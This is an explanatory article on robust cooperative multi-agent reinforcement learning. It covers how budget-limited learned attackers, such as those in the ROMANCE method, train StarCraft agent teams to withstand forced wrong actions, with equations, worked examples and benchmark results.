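# Budget-limited adversaries in robust multi-agent reinforcement learning

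## Cooperating agents, learned attackers and why the attacker needs a budget

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative kind, the agents work as a team toward a single goal. Researchers have applied it to path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control in power grids. They normally train the team in a simulator where every agent works as intended, so each agent learns to rely on the others behaving as they did in training. If one agent later takes a wrong action, receives false readings or stops responding, the whole team can fail.

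One remedy is to train the team against an attacker (also called an adversary), so that the team learns to cope when things go wrong. The attacker is a second policy, usually a learned one, that disrupts the team to lower its reward. If the attacker had unlimited power, it would win every time and the team would learn very little, so designers give it a budget, an explicit limit on how often it may attack, which agents it may attack or how strong its attacks may be.

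Ordinary team training tends to leave these weaknesses in place. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why by comparing it with training in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent in such a game can train against copies of itself, and each copy gains by finding an opponent's mistakes. Teammates share a reward, so exploiting a partner's weakness lowers the reward for all of them. They therefore learn to avoid the weakness, and it remains when training ends.

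### What the agents know and what they learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ A value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Q-learning, the classic way to learn such values. After each step, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next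 state $s'$. The agent then prefers the action with the highest value.

The standard model for teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) defines in full in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. It has $n$ agents and an environment with a true state $s$ that no agent fully observes. Agent $i$ receives its own observation $o_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$ based only on $\tau_i$, its history of observations and actions. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determines, with some randomness, the next state, and the team receives one shared reward. The joint policy $\pi$ is the collection of the agents' individual policies.

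Finding the best joint policy is very hard, because each agent's policy must specify an action for every history the agent might encounter. By Amato's count, an agent with two possible actions, two possible observations and five steps to play already has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, about four billion, and a team of two has the square of that number. Exact solutions are out of reach for any task of interest. Researchers therefore train both teams and attackers with approximate methods, which matters later for claims about worst cases.

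Most methods ease the problem by training with more information than the agents will have at execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, as the dominant approach to cooperative learning and a design principle that many different algorithms follow. The algorithm may use the global state and every agent's actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on $\tau_i$. Amato adds that nobody has formally defined the idea; he takes the extra information to include anything that would be unavailable at execution. A learned attacker fits easily into this scheme, since it can also use the global state while training runs in a simulator.

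The algorithm that recurs most often in this literature is QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe at length in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. QMIX learns two kinds of value. The agent value $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ scores one agent's action from that agent's own history. The team value $Q_{tot}$ estimates the future team reward for the joint action, and a "mixing" network computes it from all the agent values together. An earlier method, VDN, simply added the agent values up. QMIX allows a far richer combination, which may also depend on the global state, under one condition:

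$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising an agent's value $Q_i$ never lowers the team value $Q_{tot}$. Keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative enforces this condition, which makes decentralised execution work. If each agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the joint action also has the highest $Q_{tot}$, without a search through all the combinations.

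An attacker can use the same condition to lower the team's value. If it holds the teammates' actions fixed and makes agent $i$ execute the action with the lowest $Q_i$, it also reduces $Q_{tot}$ to the lowest value that changing agent $i$'s action alone can produce. This value-minimising attack takes little compute and is common in this literature, but it depends on accurate value estimates. The training data contain mostly sensible actions, so the network's estimates for disastrous ones are based on few examples. $Q_{tot}$ is also estimated on the assumption that the team acts freely after the present step, so the action with the lowest value may be the wrong choice for an attacker that intends to attack again.

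### The StarCraft test bed

Most experiments on robust teams use SMAC, the benchmark introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). It uses the battle engine of StarCraft II without the economy or the building. Each agent controls one military unit, and the game's hand-written scripts control the enemy army at the "very difficult" setting. A unit can see within a radius of nine but shoot only within a radius of six, so it has to move before it can fight. It cannot tell a teammate who is out of sight from a dead one. A living unit can move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy in range, or stop. Healing units heal instead of attacking, and dead units can only do nothing. The reward counts damage, kills and a bonus for victory, but papers usually report the win rate, which is the share of battles that end with every enemy unit dead.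 Running out of time counts as a defeat.

Most map names are shorthand for the armies, though a few maps have names of their own. A number gives the count of units and a letter gives their type: m for Marines, s for Stalkers, z for Zealots, c for Colossi and h for Hydralisks. If the name contains "vs", the team comes first and the enemy second. Otherwise, the two sides are usually identical.

| Map | Team | Enemy |
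|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac (healer), 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings |

The benchmark has 14 maps, and its public code also includes some older ones, such as 8m, in which eight Marines fight eight Marines. *SMACv2* (2022) sorts the 14 into symmetric battles, asymmetric battles in which the enemy has extra units, and "micro-trick" maps that require one particular tactic. On corridor, for instance, the six Zealots must block a narrow passage or the Zerglings will surround them. A team on a micro-trick map may depend heavily on one member, since a single Zealot that walks away from the passage on corridor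 leaves a gap.

The attacker is separate from the enemy army, which is part of the task and present in every battle. The researchers add the attacker to interfere with the team's own units, for example by making a Marine step back when its policy chose to fire.

SMAC has known weaknesses as a benchmark. *HLSMAC* (2025) reviews SMAC's successors and notes that SMACv2 generates its scenarios at random so that agents must respond to what they observe, and that SMAC-Hard varies the enemy's strategy because algorithms had learned to exploit the fixed script. A high win rate on the original maps therefore shows skill against one predictable opponent, and robustness results on those maps have the same limitation.

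### From one robot to a team

Adversarial training casts robustness as a game. Write $J(\pi, \pi_{adv})$ for the expected return when the policy π plays and the attacker $\pi_{adv}$ interferes. The attacker wants this number low and the designer wants a policy that keeps it high all the same:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\pi_{adv}} \; J(\pi, \pi_{adv}).$$

The modern form of the idea comes from work on single simulated robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted controllers trained in simulation to keep working in reality, so they treated every error in the simulator as an extra force on the robot. Their adversary learned to apply forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopping machine. The robot's policy trained for some iterations against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trained against the fixed policy, and the cycle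 repeated. On four of five tasks, policies trained this way earned a higher mean reward than the baseline even with no adversary at test time. On the fifth, an easy pendulum task, the two were about equal.

Alternation is convenient because each half is a familiar problem that standard algorithms can work on. When the attacker is fixed, the team faces a Dec-POMDP with altered dynamics, as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for attacks on observations and actions together. When the team is fixed, its behaviour becomes part of the attacker's environment, and *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) uses this to show that a worst-case attacker always exists. But working on the two halves in turn is not guaranteed to reach the solution of the whole game. *Robust Adversarial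 Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that the joint problem is neither convex for one side nor concave for the other, and that its equilibrium is typically hard to find.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained robot policies against a single adversary each, then tested them against adversaries of the same permitted strength from other training runs. Each policy scored well against its own adversary and very poorly against the others. They illustrate the problem with a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north during training, the robot learns to lean north, and a southerly wind topples it. Their method, RAP, draws one adversary at random from a small population at the start of each episode. Policies trained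 with three adversaries held up against adversaries from other training runs.

The other test altered friction and body mass, with no adversary present. On the hopping robot's validation set, the mean reward was 1,182 after ordinary training, 1,094 after training against a single adversary and 2,039 after training against a population of three. On held-out variations the figures were 472, 913 and 1,598, so the single adversary did help there. On the ant-like robot, the differences between one adversary and several were small. Randomising friction and mass in training, with no adversary, did better than the population on the hopper (2,662 and 1,636) but markedly worse on the two-legged "cheetah". The case for populations is good, but the size of the gain depends on the task.

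Work on teams soon followed. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), M3DDPG brought the max-min objective to multi-agent training in 2019, Lin and colleagues showed in 2020 that false observations could cripple a cooperative team, and RADAR built hostile members into team training in 2021. Yuan and colleagues used many attackers, as RAP had, and gave each a fixed number of forced actions, which the attacker makes an agent execute in place of the ones its policy chose. Unlike an attacker facing a single robot, an attacker facing a team can choose which agent to attack as well as when, and it can also attack the links between agents.

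### The worst case under a budget

Let $b$ stand for a budget and $\Pi_b$ for the set of all attackers that stay within it. The worst-case return of a fixed team policy π is the lowest expected return that any of them can force:

$$W_b(\pi) = \min_{\pi_{adv} \in \Pi_b} J(\pi, \pi_{adv}).$$

When the budget is zero, $W_b(\pi)$ is the clean performance $W_0(\pi)$, the team's score when nobody attacks. A larger budget can only lower $W_b(\pi)$ or leave it unchanged, because every attack allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. The goal of robust training is to find the policy with the highest $W_b(\pi)$.

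A learned attacker is a single member of $\Pi_b$, so the return it forces is at least $W_b$ and may be well above it. The score against a trained attacker therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case return but no lower bound. Vinitsky and colleagues ran into this problem when they tuned their method, because a high reward could simply mean that the adversary was weak.

Researchers state budgets in several units:

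- **Forced actions:** the number of times in an episode that the attacker may override one agent's action, which Yuan and colleagues cap at $K$.
- **Steps:** the number of time steps that contain an attack, however many agents it hits at once, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) count it in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.
- **Agents:** the number of team members, $m$ out of $n$, that the attacker may touch.
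- **Perturbation size:** the largest permitted change to an observation, a message or a physical force; *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a radius ε around each observation with a limit on the number of agents.
- **Price per attack:** a cost that the attacker pays each time it strikes, in place of a hard cap.

Converting between these units requires further information. An attacker that forces the actions of three agents at each of ten steps forces thirty actions in total, so two studies that both report "a budget of ten" may describe very different attackers.

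A limit that spans the whole episode also changes the attacker's problem. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) analyses a fixed group of hostile agents that may overwrite their actions at every step, with no cap on the total. In the worst attack, calculated backwards from the last step, the group always picks the overwrite with the lowest sum of immediate reward and remaining value, and it needs no memory of its earlier attacks. With a cap on the total, each attack leaves one fewer for later, so the attacker has to track how many it has left and save them for when they do the most damage.

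### Two routes and four budgets

An example shows how the attacker's budget affects the team's choice. A team must commit to one of two routes, each three steps long. Route A gives rewards of 1, 1 and then 5, while Route B gives 2 at every step. Each attack removes the reward from one step, the attacker knows the rewards in advance, and there is no discounting. A sensible attacker targets the steps with the highest rewards first.

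| Attacks allowed | Worst-case return of A | Worst-case return of B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no difference |

A single attack changes the best choice from route A to route B. Route A gets most of its value from one step, so losing that step cuts its total from 7 to 2. An attack on any step of route B cuts its total only from 6 to 4. Switching to B therefore lowers the team's clean performance by 1 and raises its worst case by 2. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If one occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, A averages $7 - 5p$ and B averages $6 - 2p$, so B is better once $p$ exceeds one third.

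Robust training can reduce a team's performance when no attacker is present, but Pinto and colleagues saw that performance rise. A team cannot do better than its best policy for undisturbed conditions, so a result like theirs means that ordinary training had not reached that policy and the adversary happened to help training find a better one.

The example also shows why the attacker should be capable. If it uses its single attack on the first step, route A still yields 6 and B yields 4, so the team would stay with A. If it picks the step at random, A yields about 4.7 on average and B yields 4, which again favours A. Only an attacker that waits for the third step reveals the weakness. Training with random faults, or against an attacker that has learned badly, can therefore reinforce a team's fragile plan.

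With three attacks, both routes have a return of zero. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing the returns of different choices. Here the returns are always equal, so the comparison gives no basis for shifting the team's policy towards B or any other choice.

### Attackers too strong to learn from

When Pinto and colleagues introduced adversarial training, they warned that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from achieving its task. Yuan and colleagues cap forced actions for the same reason, since the team might otherwise be "entirely destroyed".

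Evidence from 2026 supports these claims, though it comes from single robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the states of a simulated walking robot as it trained against a standard adversary. In many of them the robot had collapsed, with its torso low, its body tilted and its speed near zero. A robot learns little about walking if it spends its training in such states. Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary whenever the robot is already close to falling, so the adversary eases off at those moments. In a direct comparison on the walking task, weakening the attacks in risky states gave clearly higher returns and less variation between runs than ignoring the risk, while strengthening them in those states severely destabilised training.

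They also froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. On the same walking task, RACER then scored about 300 and the original method of Pinto and colleagues about 258, with standard deviations near 50 over five runs. The gap is small relative to the spread, and RACER also changes how it estimates values, so the direct comparison of attack strategies is better evidence. That comparison supports a slightly narrower claim than "no budget, no learning", because the adversaries in these experiments already had limits on their force. The harm came from their freedom to use that force at the worst moments, which suggests that a cap on size alone may be too loose and that the timing and total number of attacks also matter.

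A theoretical result in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) matches the bottom row of the table. Once the set of permitted attacks is large enough, every action in every state has the same minimal value under the worst attack, and the reward signal is gone. The paper gives the example of a narrow bridge. Attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take a detour if one exists, but if the bridge is the only way across, an attack that makes crossing impossible teaches the agent nothing, however long it trains. An attacker that is too strong can also make the agent too cautious. In the paper's grid-world example, an agent using standard worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal altogether.

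Their remedy is to adjust the strength of the attack in each state so that the agent can always recover a chosen fraction of the gap between worst-case and undisturbed return. This lets the agent keep learning, but it cannot replace a well-chosen budget. Suppose the attacker has three strikes but must leave half of each route's value intact. Route A is then worth 3.5 and route B is worth 3, so the team goes back to A. Schott and colleagues prove that, in general, if the permitted attacks are strong enough to destroy everything, scaling them back in this way preserves the original ranking of choices. The agent can still learn to recover from disturbances along its path, but it will not learn to prefer a safer path unless the underlying budget leaves the paths with different worst-case returns, as a budget of one or two attacks does for the two routes.

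In a team the attacker's advantage can be greater still, because many tasks fail if a single member refuses to take part. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small two-player game in which the adversary has one move that gives both players −1 whatever the partner does. An adversary that minimises reward always plays it, and the partner learns nothing. They require the adversary's policy to be the best reply to at least one policy that a partner might play, rather than giving it a budget. This rules out pure sabotage, and the partner ends up choosing between two of its actions with equal probability, which guarantees it an expected reward of 0.5 against any adversary that obeys the rule. The restriction suits a competent teammate with unfamiliar habits. A limit on the amount of damage is a more natural choice for a broken or hijacked agent, because such an agent may act in ways that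 wouldn't make sense with any partner.

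## A fixed number of forced actions per episode (ROMANCE)

ROMANCE, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, trains a team against a changing collection of attackers, each of which may force at most $K$ actions per episode. Later methods have scored higher. When Lee and colleagues reran ROMANCE in 2025, teams trained with it won 87.5% of battles against ROMANCE's type of attacker, while teams trained with their newer method won 93.6%. Lee and colleagues kept ROMANCE's definition of the problem, and their own attacker is a special case of it.

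### What the budget counts

The formal model has a long name, the limited policy adversary Dec-POMDP. It adds a number $K$ and an attacker to an ordinary Dec-POMDP. At each step the agents choose a joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The attacker sees the true state $s$, the chosen actions and the number $k$ of forced actions it has left, and it returns a joint action $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$. The environment executes $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, which determines both the reward and the next state. Over the whole episode the attacker must satisfy

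$$\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(\hat{a}_t^i \neq a_t^i) \le K,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the executed action differs from the chosen one and 0 if they are the same. The sum runs over agents as well as steps.

This definition would let an attacker strike several agents in a single step, but ROMANCE's attackers strike at most one. The published pseudocode also differs slightly from the definition, which counts only strikes that change an agent's action. The pseudocode deducts one from the budget for every strike, even when the agent had already chosen the forced action. A dead unit, for instance, has only one action available, so targeting it uses up part of the budget under the pseudocode but not under the definition.

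### Learning whom to attack, and when

On the map 8m, each of the eight Marines has up to 13 actions while alive (four moves, a stop and eight enemies to shoot at). An attacker that could replace any one Marine's action with any of the 12 others would therefore have up to 8 × 12 = 96 possible attacks at every step, plus the option of waiting.

Yuan and colleagues cut this down by splitting the attacker in two:

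$$\pi_{adv}(\hat{\mathbf{a}} \mid s, \mathbf{a}, k) = v(i \mid s, k)\; g(\hat{\mathbf{a}} \mid i, \mathbf{a}, k).$$

The victim-selection policy $v$ picks either an agent $i$ to attack or "null", which attacks no one. If $v$ picks an agent, the rule $g$ applies the value-minimising attack, which forces the victim to take the action with the lowest agent value $Q_i$ while its teammates take their intended actions. Only $v$ is trained. On 8m, it has nine choices per step, the eight agents and null.

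This makes learning much easier, but the attacker can only do as much harm as the fixed rule allows. If the agents' value estimates for bad actions are wrong, the rule can pick a weak action even when the attacker's timing is perfect. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives examples on 8m and on MMM, where each side has a healer, two Marauders and seven Marines. Value-minimising attacks often made units move back and forth, while an attack designed to break up cooperation made them retreat. The paper attributes the back-and-forth movement to QMIX's unreliable value estimates for actions other than the best one.

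### The remaining budget as part of the state

An attacker with a capped number of attacks must ration them, so its best decision depends on $k$ as well as on the position in the battle. Standard reinforcement learning, however, assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future.

The solution is to add $k$, the number of attacks remaining, to the state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertain dynamics, describes an equivalent construction that stacks copies of the environment, one for each value of $k$. Each attack moves the process down one copy. In the bottom copy the attacker has no attacks left, so the process stays there until the episode ends.

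With the team's policy fixed, let $V(s,k)$ be the lowest expected return that a ROMANCE-type attacker can leave the team, starting from state $s$ with $k$ forced actions left. Write $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(i)}$ for the joint action in which agent $i$ executes its lowest-valued action and the others do as they chose. For $k \ge 1$,

$$V(s,k) = \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma V(s',k)\big],\;\; \min_i \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(i)}) + \gamma V(s',k-1)\big] \Big\}.$$

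The left-hand term is the value of waiting, and the right-hand term is the value of attacking the best available victim. When $k = 0$, the adversary can only wait, so $V(s,0)$ is the team's ordinary value.

Route A from the two-route example has rewards of 1, 1 and 5, and an attack removes the reward from one step. The route is short enough to work through backwards from the last step.

| Attacks left | Value before step 1 | Value before step 2 | Value before step 3 |
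|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's best decision at step 2 depends on $k$. With one attack left, striking now gives the team 0 and then 5, while waiting gives it 1 and then 0, so the attacker waits. With two attacks left, striking now leaves the team with a total of 0 and waiting leaves it with 1, so the attacker strikes. The column for step 1 reproduces the worst-case returns of 7, 2, 1 and 0 found earlier.

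A StarCraft battle has too many states for such a table, so ROMANCE trains a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units to estimate the value of each choice of victim. Its attackers can therefore do less damage than the optimal attacker that defines $V(s,K)$. Even $V(s,K)$ may be higher than the true worst-case return, since an attacker that could force other actions, or attack several victims at once, might do more damage with the same $K$.

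Counting down a budget predates ROMANCE. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) studied a single decision maker whose environment may depart from its expected behaviour at most $D$ times. They also added the remaining count to the state, and proved that backward calculation solves the problem when both sides can adapt as they go. In one of their examples, a helicopter pilot choosing a route under the threat of storms can see when a storm has struck and may fly differently afterwards. The agents in a ROMANCE team do not observe $k$, so they cannot switch to a riskier plan once the attacker has used up its budget, unless they can infer this from what happens around them.

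*STA* (2026) uses the same design to test driving policies that rely on several types of sensor data. The attacker receives its remaining budget as an input and decides separately whether to attack and which type of data to corrupt.

### Three theorems, each with one side fixed

Yuan and colleagues prove three results about their model. In Theorem 1, the team's policy and the rule $g$ are fixed, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a single decision maker sees the full state. Its states are the pairs $(s,k)$, its actions are the possible victims and null, and its reward is the negative of the team's reward. An optimal policy for this process gives the best attacker that uses $g$, so standard single-agent algorithms can train the attacker.

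Theorem 2 covers the reverse case, in which the attacker is fixed and deterministic. The team then faces another Dec-POMDP with states $(s,k)$, and the best policy for it is also the best policy against this attacker. QMIX and similar algorithms can therefore train the team without being modified.

For a fixed attacker that chooses at random, Theorem 3 constructs a Dec-POMDP in which the value of any team policy is a lower bound on that policy's value against the real attacker. Improving the policy in the constructed problem therefore raises this bound. The proof has a gap because it relies on the inequality $\mathbb{E}[fg] \ge \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g]$, which Yuan and colleagues call a basic property of expectation but which fails when $f$ and $g$ are negatively correlated. For example, if $f$ is 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, and $g$ is the reverse, then $\mathbb{E}[fg]$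 is 0 but $\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g]$ is ¼.

The method does not depend on this inequality, because averaging the transitions and rewards over the attacker's random choices, while keeping track of $k$, produces a Dec-POMDP in which each team policy has exactly the value it has against the attacker. This equality is stronger than the theorem's lower bound.

The proofs also assume that each agent acts only on its current observation. The agents in the experiments carry memory from step to step, so an exact version of Theorem 1 would need to include those memories in the attacker's state. ROMANCE's victim selection uses only $s$ and $k$, and an attacker that could also read the agents' memories might choose better times to attack.

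None of the theorems covers a team and an attacker that are both learning. They show that one problem can stand in for another while one side stays fixed, but not that a neural network will find the best policy for either problem, or that training the two sides in turn will converge. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite the framework as guaranteeing convergence.

### Teaching the attacker to wait

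An untrained attacker tends to waste a limited budget by using it too early. On the map 2s3z, the team has five units, so five of the attacker's six choices are attacks. If it explored by choosing uniformly at random, it would use up eight forced actions in about ten steps and would rarely learn what a well-timed attack later in the battle could achieve.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had studied this problem in a different setting in *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization*. Their example is a shooting game with limited ammunition, where a player who fires at random will have none left when an enemy appears. They penalise a policy for departing from a reference distribution that makes the scarce action rare. Their algorithm has to identify the scarce actions, whereas in ROMANCE these are known in advance to be the attacks, and the distribution is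 set by hand.

In ROMANCE the reference distribution $p_{ref}$ gives null a probability of $1-\delta$ and divides the remaining $\delta$ equally among the $n$ agents. The attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-r_t - \lambda\, D_{KL}(v(\cdot \mid s_t,k_t)\,\|\,p_{ref})\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

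$$v(i \mid s,k) = \frac{p_{ref}(i)\,\exp\big(\bar{Q}(s,k,i)/\lambda\big)}{Z(s,k)},$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the attacker's own value estimate and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Yuan and colleagues set $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.04$. For a team of five, the attacker then starts with a probability of 0.01 of attacking each agent and 0.95 of waiting (the null action). Attacking a particular agent becomes as likely as waiting only when the attack's estimated value is higher by $0.04 \times \ln 95$, or about 0.18. If it is higher by 0.3, the attack is about 19 times as likely as waiting. If all the values were equal, the attacker would strike once in twenty steps on average and need about 160 steps to use a budget of eight attacks.

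The penalty influences how the attacker uses its budget, which remains a hard limit of $K$ with or without the penalty. When Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty, their attackers did less damage, and plots showed the attacks bunched together instead of spread over the episode.

### Keeping the attackers different

A team that trains against a single attacker can learn to beat that attacker's habits and little else, as Vinitsky and colleagues had found with single robots. ROMANCE therefore trains a population of four attackers at a time and rewards them for behaving differently. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their victim-selection policies:

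$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{j=1}^{n_p} D_{KL}\big(v^j(\cdot \mid s,k)\,\|\,\bar{v}(\cdot \mid s,k)\big),$$

where $n_p$ is the number of attackers and $\bar{v}$ is their average policy. If all the attackers behave identically, the divergence is zero. For two attackers, one of which always strikes agent 1 and the other always agent 2, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Four attackers with no choices in common reach the maximum of $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

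ROMANCE measures diversity among the attackers only at states where at least one of them strikes. At other states nearly all of them wait, so including those states would make the attackers look more alike than they are. Each attacker's training balances damage against diversity, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets how much diversity counts.

A population of four can still drift. The attackers might all abandon an early tactic once the team has learned to handle it, and the team might then forget how. To guard against this, ROMANCE keeps an archive of up to 15 attackers. The idea comes from quality-diversity algorithms, a family of evolutionary methods that collect many good solutions of different kinds instead of searching for a single best one. Yuan and colleagues call the whole procedure evolutionary generation of attackers (EGA). One generation runs as follows:

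1. The algorithm selects four attackers from the archive, favouring those that drive the current team's return lowest.
2. The team's policy stays fixed while the four attackers play against it and update their victim selection.
3. The attackers stay fixed while the team plays against each of them and updates its values with QMIX.
4. The algorithm considers the four updated attackers for the archive, one at a time.

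For each new attacker, the algorithm finds the most similar attacker already in the archive, again using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm adds the new one. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive exceeds its capacity, the algorithm removes the oldest attacker. Unlike many evolutionary algorithms, it does not use crossover between attackers, and the ordinary training update serves as mutation.

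The algorithm considers how much damage attackers do when selecting them from the archive, but not when deciding which ones to delete. It can replace a strong attacker with a weaker near-copy by chance, or delete it because it is old. If all four newcomers in each generation differ enough from the existing members, they can replace a full archive of 15 in four generations. Training lasts 800 generations, so the archive may protect less against forgetting early tactics than intended.

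The team's training data contain, for each step, the action that the agent chose and the reward from the action it actually executed. If a Marine chooses to fire and the attacker makes it retreat, the record pairs "fire" with the result of retreating. This mismatch follows from Theorem 2. The team has to learn what its choices are worth when the attacker sometimes overrides them.

### Results on six StarCraft maps

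Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six SMAC maps, with five training runs of each method. They compared it with plain QMIX, a team trained under random attacks, RARL (training against a single learned attacker, after Pinto and colleagues) and RAP (training against a population of attackers, after Vinitsky and colleagues). The test attackers came from additional runs of EGA, and none of the teams had faced them in training. Two of the maps are small, 3m (three Marines on each side) and 3s_vs_3z (three Stalkers against three Zealots).

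The table gives average win rates under these attackers, in per cent, with $K$ the number of forced actions allowed in training.

| Map | $K$ | Plain QMIX | Random attacks | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m | 4 | 20.7 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 30.9 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
| 8m | 5 | 42.7 | 55.6 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
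| MMM | 8 | 37.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 6 | 35.2 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |
| Mean | – | 32 | 53 | 58 | 70 | 83 |

ROMANCE came first on all six maps. Its lead over plain QMIX, random attacks and RARL was statistically significant on every map, and its lead over RAP was significant on four. On 8m it led RAP by less than two points, well within the variation between runs.

This robustness came with little loss of performance when nobody attacked. On 2s3z the clean win rates were 92.8% for plain QMIX, 96.4% for RARL, 98.1% for RAP and 97.9% for ROMANCE. Over the six maps, ROMANCE's clean score was significantly better than plain QMIX's on one, significantly worse on one, and about the same on the other four. RARL's clean performance dropped more, with a win rate of 76.9% on 1c3s5z compared with 88.8% for plain QMIX. Yuan and colleagues attribute RARL's weaker clean scores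 to its focus on the worst case, which makes the team too pessimistic.

The methods differed much less under random attacks. On 3m, plain QMIX won 78.7% of battles and ROMANCE won 78.1%. On 8m, RAP scored slightly higher than ROMANCE, but the difference between the two was significant on only one of the six maps. On 2s3z, plain QMIX won 78.8% under random attacks and 26.7% under the learned ones, so testing only with random faults would have made that team seem fairly robust.

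The test attackers favour ROMANCE to some extent. They come from its own generator, so they use the same forced-action rule and sparse timing as the attackers it trained against. They were also developed against other teams, so a new attacker trained against the finished ROMANCE team might find weaknesses they missed. The scores are good evidence that ROMANCE copes with new attackers similar to those it trained against, but weaker evidence about its worst-case performance.

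Recorded battles on MMM suggest what the ROMANCE team learned. When the attacker drew a Marauder away early on, the plain QMIX team kept advancing without it and took heavy losses. The ROMANCE team pulled back and waited for the Marauder to rejoin. Later in the battle, the attacker stopped the healer from treating Marines that were close to death, and healthy ROMANCE units moved forward to replace and cover them. These episodes were selected, so they show how a team can respond but not how often it does.

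The approach also works with methods other than QMIX. Yuan and colleagues combined it with VDN and with QPLEX, which can represent a wider range of team values, and both became considerably more robust on 2s3z.

### More attacks than the team trained for

A real disturbance may exceed the training budget, so Yuan and colleagues took teams trained on 2s3z with eight forced actions and tested them with six to fourteen. Plain QMIX had trained without attacks. The table shows win rates in per cent.

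| Forced actions in the test | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 59.2 | 42.1 | 26.7 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Random attacks | 69.3 | 56.8 | 48.3 | 34.7 | 25.5 | 19.8 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
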